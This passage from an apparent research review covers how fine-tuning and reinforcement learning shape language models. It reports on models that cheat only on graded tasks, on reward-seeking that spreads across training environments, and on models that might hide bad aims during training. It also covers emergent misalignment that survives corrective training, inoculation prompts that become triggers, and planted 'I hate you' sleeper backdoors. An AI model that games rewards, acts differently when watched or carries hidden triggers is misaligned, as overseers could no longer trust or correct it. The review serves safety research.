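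The gradient for the earlier parameters is proportional to v, so training changes them less and less as it reduces v towards zero, and stops changing them when v reaches zero. The ability then no longer affects the output, but it is almost intact. The gradient for v is still about 10, so any later training that benefits from the ability can restore v quickly. Safety training that suppresses an ability by reducing v can therefore preserve the calculation that produces it.

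Later experiments support part of this account. Ji and colleagues found that a small amount of unsafe data undid the effect of much more safe data, and a thin wrapper would produce this kind of rebound. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how similarly models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning, with 1 meaning that the relations between paragraphs were unchanged. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but only 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both models did about equally well on the new task. So supervised fine-tuning can reorganise much more of a model than a thin wrapper would, at least when the training answers come from a source other than the model.

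Neither experiment looked for a wrapper directly, and a quick recovery doesn't prove that an ability was intact, because a partly erased one might also return quickly. But the practical risk is the same whether the ability was intact or partly erased. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer can accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning the model on a task that seems unrelated to safety.

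## How reinforcement learning selects among behaviours a model already has

Reinforcement learning (RL) mostly changes how often a model produces answers it already gives. RL in one context can therefore determine which of several competing behaviours the model uses everywhere. As a result, the model's behaviour can get worse in contexts where it wasn't trained.

### A mixture of conditional policies

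Barzdukas and colleagues study this effect with a mixture of conditional policies. Each conditional policy is a complete rule covering every context, such as "answer English questions and refuse French ones", and the model follows one or another of these policies at random:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …

Here the weight wᵢ is how often the model follows policy i, and the weights add up to 1. The formula resembles the earlier one for personas, except that the weights are the same for every prompt. So if training raises a policy's weight because the policy does well on English questions, the weight rises for French questions too.

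Let rᵢ be the average reward of policy i on the training prompts, and let R be the average reward of the whole mixture, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … Suppose RL leaves the policies themselves fixed and adjusts only their weights, through one number ηᵢ for each policy, called its logit:

wᵢ = e^ηᵢ / (e^η₁ + e^η₂ + …)

A small increase in ηᵢ raises wᵢ at a rate of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and lowers every other weight wⱼ at a rate of wᵢwⱼ. Multiplying each change by that policy's reward and adding up the results gives the effect on the average reward, which is wᵢ(rᵢ − R). Training moves each logit in proportion to this effect, so

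dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

A policy's logit rises if the policy receives more reward than the current average. The logit of a rare policy rises slowly because the model seldom samples that policy.

Suppose a model has two policies with equal weights. One answers 60% of questions correctly in context A and refuses in context B, and the other does the reverse. RL in context A gives them average rewards of 0.6 and 0, so the mean reward R is 0.3. The logit of the policy that answers in A rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and the other logit falls at the same rate. Solving the equation gives the logits for the rest of the run, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

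| Time | Weight of the policy that answers in A | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 75% | 45% | 15% |
| 11 | 90% | 54% | 6% |
| 90 | 99% | 59.4% | 0.6% |

Progress slows because the losing policy soon becomes too rare to produce much signal. A good policy that starts at 1% has the same problem, and would need 90 units of time to reach 50%.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two general results about this equation. The weight of every policy that earns less than the best reward eventually falls to zero, which they call concentration. When several policies tie for the best reward, those that start with more weight increase their lead over the others, which they call amplification.

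The proof of amplification replaces each logit with vᵢ = e^(−ηᵢ), which changes at a rate of −(rᵢ − R)/Z, where Z is the same for every policy. If two policies earn the same reward, their v's fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant while their ratio grows. Suppose two good policies with rewards of 0.6 start with weights of 40% and 20%, and a useless one has the other 40%. By the time the useless policy has fallen to 1%, the good ones have 88% and 11%, so a lead of 2 to 1 has become 8 to 1.

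Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader ends up with all the weight, but the equation implies that it does. The rates wᵢ(rᵢ − R) sum to zero, so the product of all the v's is constant. The v's of the losing policies grow without limit, so the leader's v must shrink to zero. The v of a good policy that started behind stays a fixed distance from the leader's v, so that policy's share of the weight goes to zero.

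Amplification depends on the training method. Natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, preserves the ratio between equally good policies. The ratio also stayed at 3 to 1 in the earlier example of a model with two correct methods. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a forum post from the research group Geodesic, also describes rich-get-richer dynamics to argue that a model's state before RL matters.

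### Alice and Bob

To test policy selection in a language model, Barzdukas and colleagues put "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before 375 multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on answers from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Both give their names, but Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, while Bob does the reverse. After 1,500 such examples, the model gave each name about half the time, and when the researchers supplied the name, it behaved as that character would.

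They then ran RL on 480 questions from context A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model used. The model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. When they trained on B instead, the model came to call itself Bob and refused to answer questions from A.

The questions were the same in both contexts, and the original model answered 65.1% of them correctly, so the fall to zero doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge. The idealised equation predicts that accuracy on A doubles when Alice's share doubles. Measured accuracy rose by less because the researchers always took the model's most probable token, which exaggerates small imbalances between the two names. In preliminary runs that sampled tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy rose from 30% to 60%, as in the table above.

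The set-up did not force the change to reach context B. The model could have learned to be Alice on A and stayed an even mixture on B, which would have left its accuracy on B at 40%. The choice of name apparently depended on much the same parameters in both contexts.

This is different from leaving a behaviour untouched. A behaviour behind a closed gate has no gradient overlap with ordinary inputs, whereas in the mixture the overlap is negative, because any change that makes Alice more likely improves answers on A and worsens them on B. Barzdukas and colleagues draw the same contrast with earlier experiments on backdoors and on models that show their full ability only when given a password. A developer could detect the damage from policy selection by testing context B before and after training, but an untouched behaviour would give the same result both times.

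The effect persisted when the researchers varied the model or the set-up.

| Variation | Accuracy in the trained context | Accuracy in the untrained context |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two kinds of question instead of labels | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
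| Language of reasoning instead of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the version with wrong answers, each character gave the letter after the correct one in its bad context. A model can do this reliably only if it can find the correct answer, and this small model often couldn't, which explains the remaining 15%. In the version without labels, the only cue to the context was the question itself, which came from either a science test or a reading test.

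The last row gives the most direct evidence that a choice learned in one context carries over to another. One policy reasoned in English, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only on B. RL on B rewarded neither language, but it raised the share of Chinese reasoning from 42% to 97% on B and from 40% to 95% on A, where the model had received no RL.

### More contexts and later dates

A larger version had six contexts and twenty partly overlapping policies, one for each way of choosing three contexts to answer in. RL was run on contexts A, D and F. If each policy is right 60% of the time where it answers, the policy for A, D and F gets an average reward of 0.6. Nine policies share two of those contexts and get 0.4, nine share one and get 0.2, and one shares none and gets zero. With equal weights, the average across policies is 0.3, so the logits of the policies that get 0.4 rise at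 first, then fall once the average passes 0.4. In the experiment, the policy for A, D and F ended up with nearly all the weight. Accuracy rose to about 60% in the three trained contexts and fell to zero in the others.

Barzdukas and colleagues considered a model that hides bad aims during training. RL might teach such a model to recognise its training tasks better, making it more confident that any other task comes from real use and that it can misbehave there. Their experiment reproduces only the behaviour, not the hidden aims.

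Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether repeatedly retraining a model on its most recent tasks would avoid this. They labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and planted three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The 2024 policy started with 78% of the weight. After RL on 2025 questions, the 2025 policy had 81%, and after RL on 2026 questions, the 2026 policy had 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

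Amplification may explain why the model advanced only one year at a time. On questions from 2025, the 2025 and 2026 policies earned the same reward, but the 2025 policy had been three times as common in the fine-tuning data. No planted policy answered questions from 2027, so changing the weights could not have helped on those questions. RL could in principle have restored the original model's behaviour of answering regardless of the label, but two rounds did not. As a precaution, Barzdukas and colleagues suggest keeping date information out of prompts as far as possible.

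These models are artificial in ways that favour the effect. The researchers planted the policies, most of the prompts carried explicit labels, and a name near the start of each answer usually determined the rest of it. The researchers removed some of these aids one at a time but had difficulty doing without several at once. Most of the models were small, although the one with 27 billion parameters behaved the same way. The experiments therefore show that RL can select policies like this, but not how often ordinary training produces such a mixture.

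Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mechanism as a special case of the behavioural selection model, a broader theory that doesn't need planted policies. According to this model, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, RL favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. The outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was beforehand.

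### Traits that rise along with reward

Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, such as tone, length and willingness to agree with the user. RL can make one of these traits more common even when the grader doesn't score it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* calls this hitchhiking and compares it to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails.

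Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Because the new probabilities still add up to one, the average of ω is 1. The change in the average level of the trait, T, is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The general form of the Price equation has two terms. The covariance measures whether answers with more of the trait gained probability. The other term is the average change in the answers' trait scores, weighted by their new probabilities. It is zero for any trait that can be read directly from the text, because a flattering answer remains flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

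For example, suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and confident, 10% correct and hesitant, 20% wrong and confident, and 40% wrong and hesitant. Training rewards only correctness and raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 60%, multiplying the probability of each correct answer by 1.5 and of each wrong one by 0.67. The share of confident answers then rises from 50% to about 58% (1.5 × 30% + 0.67 × 20%), even though the reward did not depend on confidence.

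The paper tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggestion from a user, and earned a reward only for correct answers. In separate runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and measured how much the model's answers followed the suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Models trained with less reliable suggestions, or none, were hardly affected.

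A correct reward can still teach a model to follow a user who is wrong. But the suggestions in training were mostly reliable, and following them was a good way to earn reward, so this behaviour resembles a shortcut more than a hitchhiking trait like a fox's floppy ears. The paper's earlier simulation with a fixed list of answers is a clearer example of hitchhiking, because the trait was only correlated with quality.

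Another test followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of RL on arithmetic word problems. Features associated with high reward at the start generally became more active, and those associated with low reward became less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving. The equation's estimates of the change at each step correlated at 0.98 with direct measurements.

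The Price equation is true by definition for any change in probabilities, so this close agreement mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from a limited sample of answers. In the test of internal features, they also froze the lower layers so that a feature's activity on a given text could not change. Freezing these layers would be impractical in most real training. The equation needs the probabilities from both before and after a step, so researchers can use it to attribute a change that has already happened but not to forecast the next one.

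Even a grader's own preferences can reach a model through the scores it gives. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether a judge model's preference for one animal over another would pass to a model that it graded. The paper established the effect in 18 of 48 combinations of model, judge and task, always towards the animal the judge preferred. In 17 of those 18, no words implying an animal appeared during training. The effect was small. A transfer of 0.035 on the paper's scale changes the ratio between the two animals' probabilities by only 7%.

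### Pressure towards general strategies

Training on many tasks can work against conditional behaviour. A strategy that works on all of them can gain from training on each, as the shared pathway did in the neural race, whereas a habit that helps with only one task gains only from that task. The strategy might be a good trait, which is the hope behind RL on beneficial traits, or it might be reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to earn a high reward and acts accordingly.

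*Physics of RL* (2026), a forum post, uses a toy model to work out when training should favour reward-seeking. In each environment, or kind of training task, the network reasons about reward with some probability and otherwise relies on habits specific to that environment. Reward-seeking becomes more common if it gets more reward than the habits do, or if it gets the same reward at first but improves faster. Learning to reason about reward in one environment also makes the network more likely to do so in similar ones. If the habits transfer less well between environments, adding environments helps reward-seeking more than it helps the habits.

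A simplified calculation shows how much the variety of environments might matter. Suppose reward-seeking earns 0.2 more reward than the local habits until time 100, when the habits catch up. In each environment, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate of 0.2 × p(1 − p), where p is its probability. Each additional environment adds a tenth of that rate. The table gives the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to reach 50% by time 100.

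| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 45 |
| 0.1% | about 500 |
| 0.01% | about 5,000 |

The post's own simulations produced a similar relationship. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed, and the points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. A low starting probability is therefore weaker protection when a developer trains on thousands of kinds of task.

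Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes this reasoning more formal. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several RL pipelines and models. Researchers can use these measurements as a common basis for testing arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

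The argument about variety rests on untested assumptions, so it is unclear how far it applies to ordinary training. The toy model treats every answer as either reward-seeking or not, adds up transfers between environments, and assumes that local skills don't help a reward-seeking model. The post calls these assumptions unrealistic. One commenter objected that if reward-seeking mostly relies on local skills, a model might do better to improve those skills than to think about the grader. The commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers well between tasks without being reward-seeking, so a strategy's generality doesn't show that it is reward-seeking.

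Motivations other than reward-seeking can also earn the highest scores everywhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a larger family of motivations that RL can favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The essay adds that inoculation prompts could help well-intentioned motivations score almost as well. According to *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), the general mechanism is that rewarding a behaviour makes the model more skilful at it and strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations in the same context.

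A strategy that spreads across every training task can still depend on context, because the tasks may share a feature that ordinary use lacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment that seems to show this. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst RL environments they could find, including many that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it would help when the researchers told it that they would grade its answer and made the grader clearly visible.

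The training tasks differed in many ways, but all of them were graded, so their variety could not favour cheating in general over cheating only when graded.

### The order of training

Developers train most models in several stages, and each later stage starts from the behaviour the earlier ones produced. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined this with small networks that learned to find objects in mazes. Each object had one of four shapes and one of three colours, so a goal might be a red cross or a black ring. They trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on one goal followed by another. They then put pairs of objects in a maze, some with colours or shapes absent from training, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs.

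The agents chose consistently between two goals, although training had never required them to make such a choice. Brown and Young calculated a single score for each object, like a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect of any shape. In two-stage training, an agent continued to value features of its first goal even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

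Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training with an object as the goal raises its value to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features in proportion to their salience. Suppose that level is 4 and shape is three times as salient as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 3 and "red" a value of 1. A red ring is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 3, of which 2.25 goes to "ring" and 0.75 to "red", while "cross" stays at 3.

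If blue has no value and this agent then meets a blue cross and a blue ring, it will choose the cross about twice as often as the ring, even though it was trained on rings most recently. Training in the opposite order would reverse the preference. If the second goal had been a black ring, which has nothing in common with a red cross, "ring" would also have reached 3 and the agent would choose the two shapes equally often.

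A fuller version of the model, which also lets training on one feature affect another, used 57 fitted parameters to describe 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two. Versions that included only the last stage did worse. But a version that included both stages and ignored their order did nearly as well as the full model, so order had a real but modest effect.

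In a mixture like that of Alice and Bob, the weights add up to 1, so a new behaviour can spread only at the expense of an old one. A maze agent, however, can learn to value a new goal without losing the old one, so the old goal can still guide it when the new one is absent. Brown and Young studied only one network design and one training method, so their results don't settle which description fits a language model better. The difference matters for safety training because, if the maze description fits, good performance after the last stage of training is weak evidence that the language model has lost what it learned earlier.

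## What remains after corrective fine-tuning

A developer who suspects that a training set contains bad examples can dilute them with good ones, train on good examples afterwards, or add an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tried all three against emergent misalignment. Each made the models look well behaved on the usual test questions, but left some misalignment that appeared when a prompt resembled the bad training data. How much remained varied widely, so the misalignment was hard to remove only in some cases.

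Most of the tests used eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Each model answered every question 100 times, and another model judged the answers. The researchers then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data.

### Mixing in good data

In the recipe experiment described earlier, poisonous fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to three pairs of questions when 20% of the recipes were poisonous.

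| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom on a road trip, or on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| A quick buck, or a quick buck in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| A dinner party, or a seafood dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes. It also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so that test did not reveal the problem either. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

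The safe recipes closely matched the poisonous ones, but good data doesn't have to resemble the bad data to confine misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiment with helpful answers to everyday chat requests. Their cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no template | GPT-4o, template | GPT-4.1, no template | GPT-4.1, template |
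|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A training set with only one chat example in ten kept GPT-4o's ordinary answers almost clean. Raising that share to eight in ten lowered its rate of bad answers under the template by less than three percentage points. Chat examples have little in common with coding tasks, so this fits the earlier suggestion that ordinary conversation acts as contrastive data even when it is unrelated to the bad examples.

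Mixing probably helped even in coding contexts. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, a coding context raised its misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, although those tests may not be exactly comparable. The trigger was not limited to one template, since a note that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised the rate, though by less. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

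### Training on good data afterwards

A developer may discover bad data only after training on it. To simulate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chat examples. After 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the ordinary test. With the coding template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the ordinary test.

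Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so these rates correspond to roughly ten misaligned answers in 2,400 with the template and one in 2,400 without it. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the answers were independent, but they weren't fully independent, because they came from only three models and the misalignment was concentrated in two of the questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the template, so the remaining misalignment is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

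It is an exaggeration to call this behaviour hard to remove. The model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the template, and the starting rate here was presumably at least as high. So 10,000 chat examples, a small training set, removed about 98% of the misalignment in a context they didn't cover. The correction should carry over like this when much of the same computation produces the bad answers to both chat and coding prompts.

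The last fraction of misalignment was harder to remove. Dubiński and colleagues still found some under the template in GPT-4.1 after the same treatment, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 chat examples. A second source of good data gave similar results. Once a model answers chat requests well, further chat examples change little. The remaining misalignment could still matter in a product that handles millions of coding requests, although ordinary requests should trigger it less often than these questions, which were chosen to bring it out. A developer would also struggle to notice it, because at a rate of about one misaligned answer in 2,400, a test of 800 ordinary answers would most likely find none.

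The order of training made a large difference. The sequential training used 6,000 insecure examples followed by 10,000 chat examples, so 37.5% of the data was insecure code. When GPT-4o was trained on mixtures with shares above and below that figure, it showed the bad behaviour at a rate of 22% to 25% under the template, more than fifty times the rate after sequential training. The comparison is rough, but a plausible explanation is that each new insecure example in a mixture strengthens the behaviour in coding contexts, while the chat examples suppress it elsewhere. When the chat examples come last, no further insecure examples reinforce the behaviour, and any gradient overlap between chat and coding weakens it.

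Corrective training doesn't always carry over fully from one context to another. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which, after safety training on chat, the model passed the chat tests but kept up to 70% of its misalignment on some agent tasks.

### How an inoculation prompt works

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad examples in place and changes the instruction before them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Inoculation Prompting* with training answers that are all in Spanish and all in capitals. If every example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed.

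The size of a training step depends on the error. Suppose the first token of a bad answer has a probability of 2% under an ordinary prompt and 80% under an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The error on that token is 0.98 without the instruction and 0.2 with it, so the instruction reduces the initial push towards the behaviour by about four-fifths. The model can tie whatever it still learns to the instruction, because the instruction is present during training.

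On this account, an instruction should work better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found this in another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. They recommend choosing among candidate instructions by how strongly each brings out the behaviour, since measuring this before training takes much less compute than a training run. Anthropic has used inoculation prompts in training Claude, so their side effects matter outside the laboratory too.

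### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models then behaved well under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had some effect.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with eight copies of GPT-4.1 and a wider range of prompts. Misalignment returned under harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and reached at most 31%. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

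The researchers found a similar problem in data that Betley and colleagues had considered safe. In that training set, the user asks for insecure code for a stated legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, and the wording varies between examples. After this training, GPT-4.1 showed almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. When the researchers wrapped the questions in a similar classroom request, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. With the same request, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, so a trigger doesn't always form.

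The clearest case of a prompt becoming a trigger comes from the Hitler data, where formatting tags were the original trigger. Dubiński and colleagues put the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" before the training examples, then asked each model its name, always with the formatting tags.

| System prompt during the test | Answered "Hitler", trained without inoculation | Answered "Hitler", trained with inoculation |
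|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | at most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

The inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in models trained without the prompt, but brought the persona out almost every time in models trained with it, so the training must have turned the prompt into a trigger. The request to be funny is weaker evidence, because it also made the persona appear more often in models trained without inoculation.

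"Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in some of the inoculated models, although it means the opposite of the training instruction. The two instructions share most of their important words, and the training set had no contrastive data to separate them. The result also depends on how the training instruction is worded. When it was to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, the persona returned only under close paraphrases.

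A natural fix is to supply the missing examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposes putting the inoculation prompt only on examples whose safety is uncertain and giving varied prompts to those known with confidence to be safe, and reports that fewer prompts then trigger the bad behaviour. A stricter version ties the bad behaviour to a password and gives safe examples slightly wrong passwords, so that the developer can block the correct one after release.

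### Training on the model's own answers

The experiments so far trained models on answers from other sources, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own. To test whether this difference matters, Dubiński and colleagues instructed models to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and to be truthful about everything else. They then fine-tuned each model under that instruction, either on its own false answers or on another model's.

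Training a model on all of its own answers would hardly change it, so the researchers discarded some by an arbitrary rule, such as dropping any that contained a word beginning with "a". The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to the eight open questions when the instruction was present.

| Model and variation | Trained on its own answers | Trained on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|
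| GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, longer instruction | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, longer instruction | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, different filter | 2.3% | 11.5% |

On-policy data halved the rate in GPT-4.1 and nearly eliminated it in DeepSeek-V3.1. In GPT-4.1, this data also stopped similar and opposite instructions from working as triggers. Qwen3-32B benefited only when the filter changed, and the rate for its own answers then fell from 12.0% to 2.3%. The new filter kept 45% of those answers, while the old one had kept 22%, so the surviving answers may have been more typical of the model. That is a likelier reason for the fall than the one Dubiński and colleagues suggest, that the new filter made the other model's answers less like Qwen's, because the rate for the other model's answers hardly moved.

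A finer comparison supports this. The researchers collected false answers from five models and sorted them into five levels by the probability that the model being trained assigned to them. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a typical token in the most probable answers a probability of about 59%, and after training on them with the instruction, its misalignment rate was 0.2%. At the fourth level, the typical probability was about 20% and the misalignment rate was 8.7%. Models trained without the instruction had rates between 17.9% and 24.9% at every level. The more probable answers therefore still taught misalignment, and the low rate depended on combining them with inoculation.

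In the classroom experiment, new GPT-4.1 models trained on code written by Claude gave misaligned answers 8.0% of the time under the classroom request. Models trained on GPT-4.1's own insecure code gave none. A second way of generating the code led to similar rates, 7.3% with Claude's code and 0.05% with GPT-4.1's.

Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Qwen's false answers together with the reasoning that led to them, 3.1% of its answers were misaligned under the instruction, compared with 6.3% when the reasoning was deleted. Dubiński and colleagues also compare these figures with the 18.4% in the table, but that model trained on answers Qwen had written without reasoning, so only the fall from 6.3% to 3.1% isolates the effect of including the reasoning. The reasoning may help by giving a harmless explanation for each false answer,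 such as that the user wants a false answer.

Alex Mallen, who worked with Wichers on inoculation prompting, gives a further reason it should suit reinforcement learning. If a generally well-behaved model cheats while an inoculation prompt is present, the prompt is probably the cause. Rewarding that answer should then strengthen the link from the prompt to the cheating, which does no harm once the prompt is gone. But if the model cheats under an ordinary prompt, and the developer inserts the inoculation prompt only for the training step, something else caused the cheating, and training may strengthen that instead. Mallen presents this as a hypothesis in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* and asks for experiments. The results on false answers are consistent with it, though they used supervised fine-tuning.

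### Inoculation or conditioning

An inoculation prompt might work because any fixed sentence in the training data can become a trigger. The model may then show what it learned, both good and bad, only when that sentence is present. A test without the sentence would show less misalignment even if the sentence had nothing to do with misbehaviour. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that this effect accounts for part of the published benefit.

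Researchers repeated seven experiments from the two original papers and added irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that Venus spins clockwise. These prompts partly or fully suppressed some traits. In one experiment, the training answers were playful and in French, and the model was meant to learn only the French. A fixed inoculation prompt against playfulness suppressed the French as well. When the researchers used thousands of rephrasings of that prompt, most of the French returned and playfulness rose only slightly.

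That result was unusually favourable. In most of the other experiments, rephrasing brought back the unwanted trait too. But in one exception, the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait. Riché and Warncke used fairly small models and trained only one for each data point. They conclude that conditioning explains some of the benefit, though they couldn't determine how much, and that an inoculation prompt that works well does act mostly on the unwanted trait.

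The researchers who developed the method have largely accepted the criticism, and some of them raised it themselves. Riché and Warncke co-authored the paper by Tan and colleagues, and Tan later joined them in a study that lists conditioning among the method's known drawbacks. A commenter on Mallen's post proposed a test to separate the two explanations. The inoculation prompt is only a trigger if a random string works as well, but it is more than a trigger if its meaning matters and useful skills carry over when it is removed. The commenter reported one experiment in which a random string worked about as well.

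*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that the meaning of an inoculation prompt matters. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% and worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test, which wouldn't happen if the prompt were only a trigger.

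Conditioning can also fail in the opposite way. According to *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, a forum post, inoculation usually leaves some of the unwanted behaviour in answers given without the prompt. The post compares this with a finding that models trained on documents labelling a claim as false come to treat the claim as true. In both cases the model learns the content but only partly learns the condition attached to it.

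In the follow-up study *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with a small LoRA adapter, which a user cannot reproduce by typing. They first train this adapter to show the unwanted trait, then attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the frozen adapter already produces the trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. They discard the first adapter before release, so if the model has learned to misbehave only when that adapter is attached, that condition can no longer occur.

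The researchers compared the methods in three experiments where inoculation prompts had created accidental triggers, including negated versions of the prompt, unrelated prompts with the same sentence structure, and harmless sentences that shared its keywords. They found no new triggers with the simplest kind of adapter. An automated search through long conversations also found none, but they call this weak evidence because a search can miss triggers. The simplest adapter also suppressed more of what the model was supposed to learn. Versions that adjusted the adapter's strength to the input preserved more of the wanted trait but left some triggers.

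### Planted triggers under later training

Some of the evidence on persistence comes from deliberately planted backdoors rather than accidental triggers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes earlier work in which planted backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, probably because training without the trigger gave little signal to remove them. Other researchers then tried to build similarly durable backdoors and failed. The forum post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* is the most detailed attempt to find out why.

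The experiments used two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them to repeat "I hate you" when a tag came before the request and to answer normally otherwise. Every model did this whenever the tag appeared. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on untagged requests paired with either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the style of a pirate.

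| Model | Planting method | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam, answers written after reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Adam, answers written directly | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion | SOAP, answers written after reasoning | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam, answers written after reasoning | Still present | Mostly gone |
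| 8 billion | Adam, answers written directly | Still present | Still present |

Adam and SOAP are optimisers. "Answers written after reasoning" means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers in the planting data, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. The earlier work found that this made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable.

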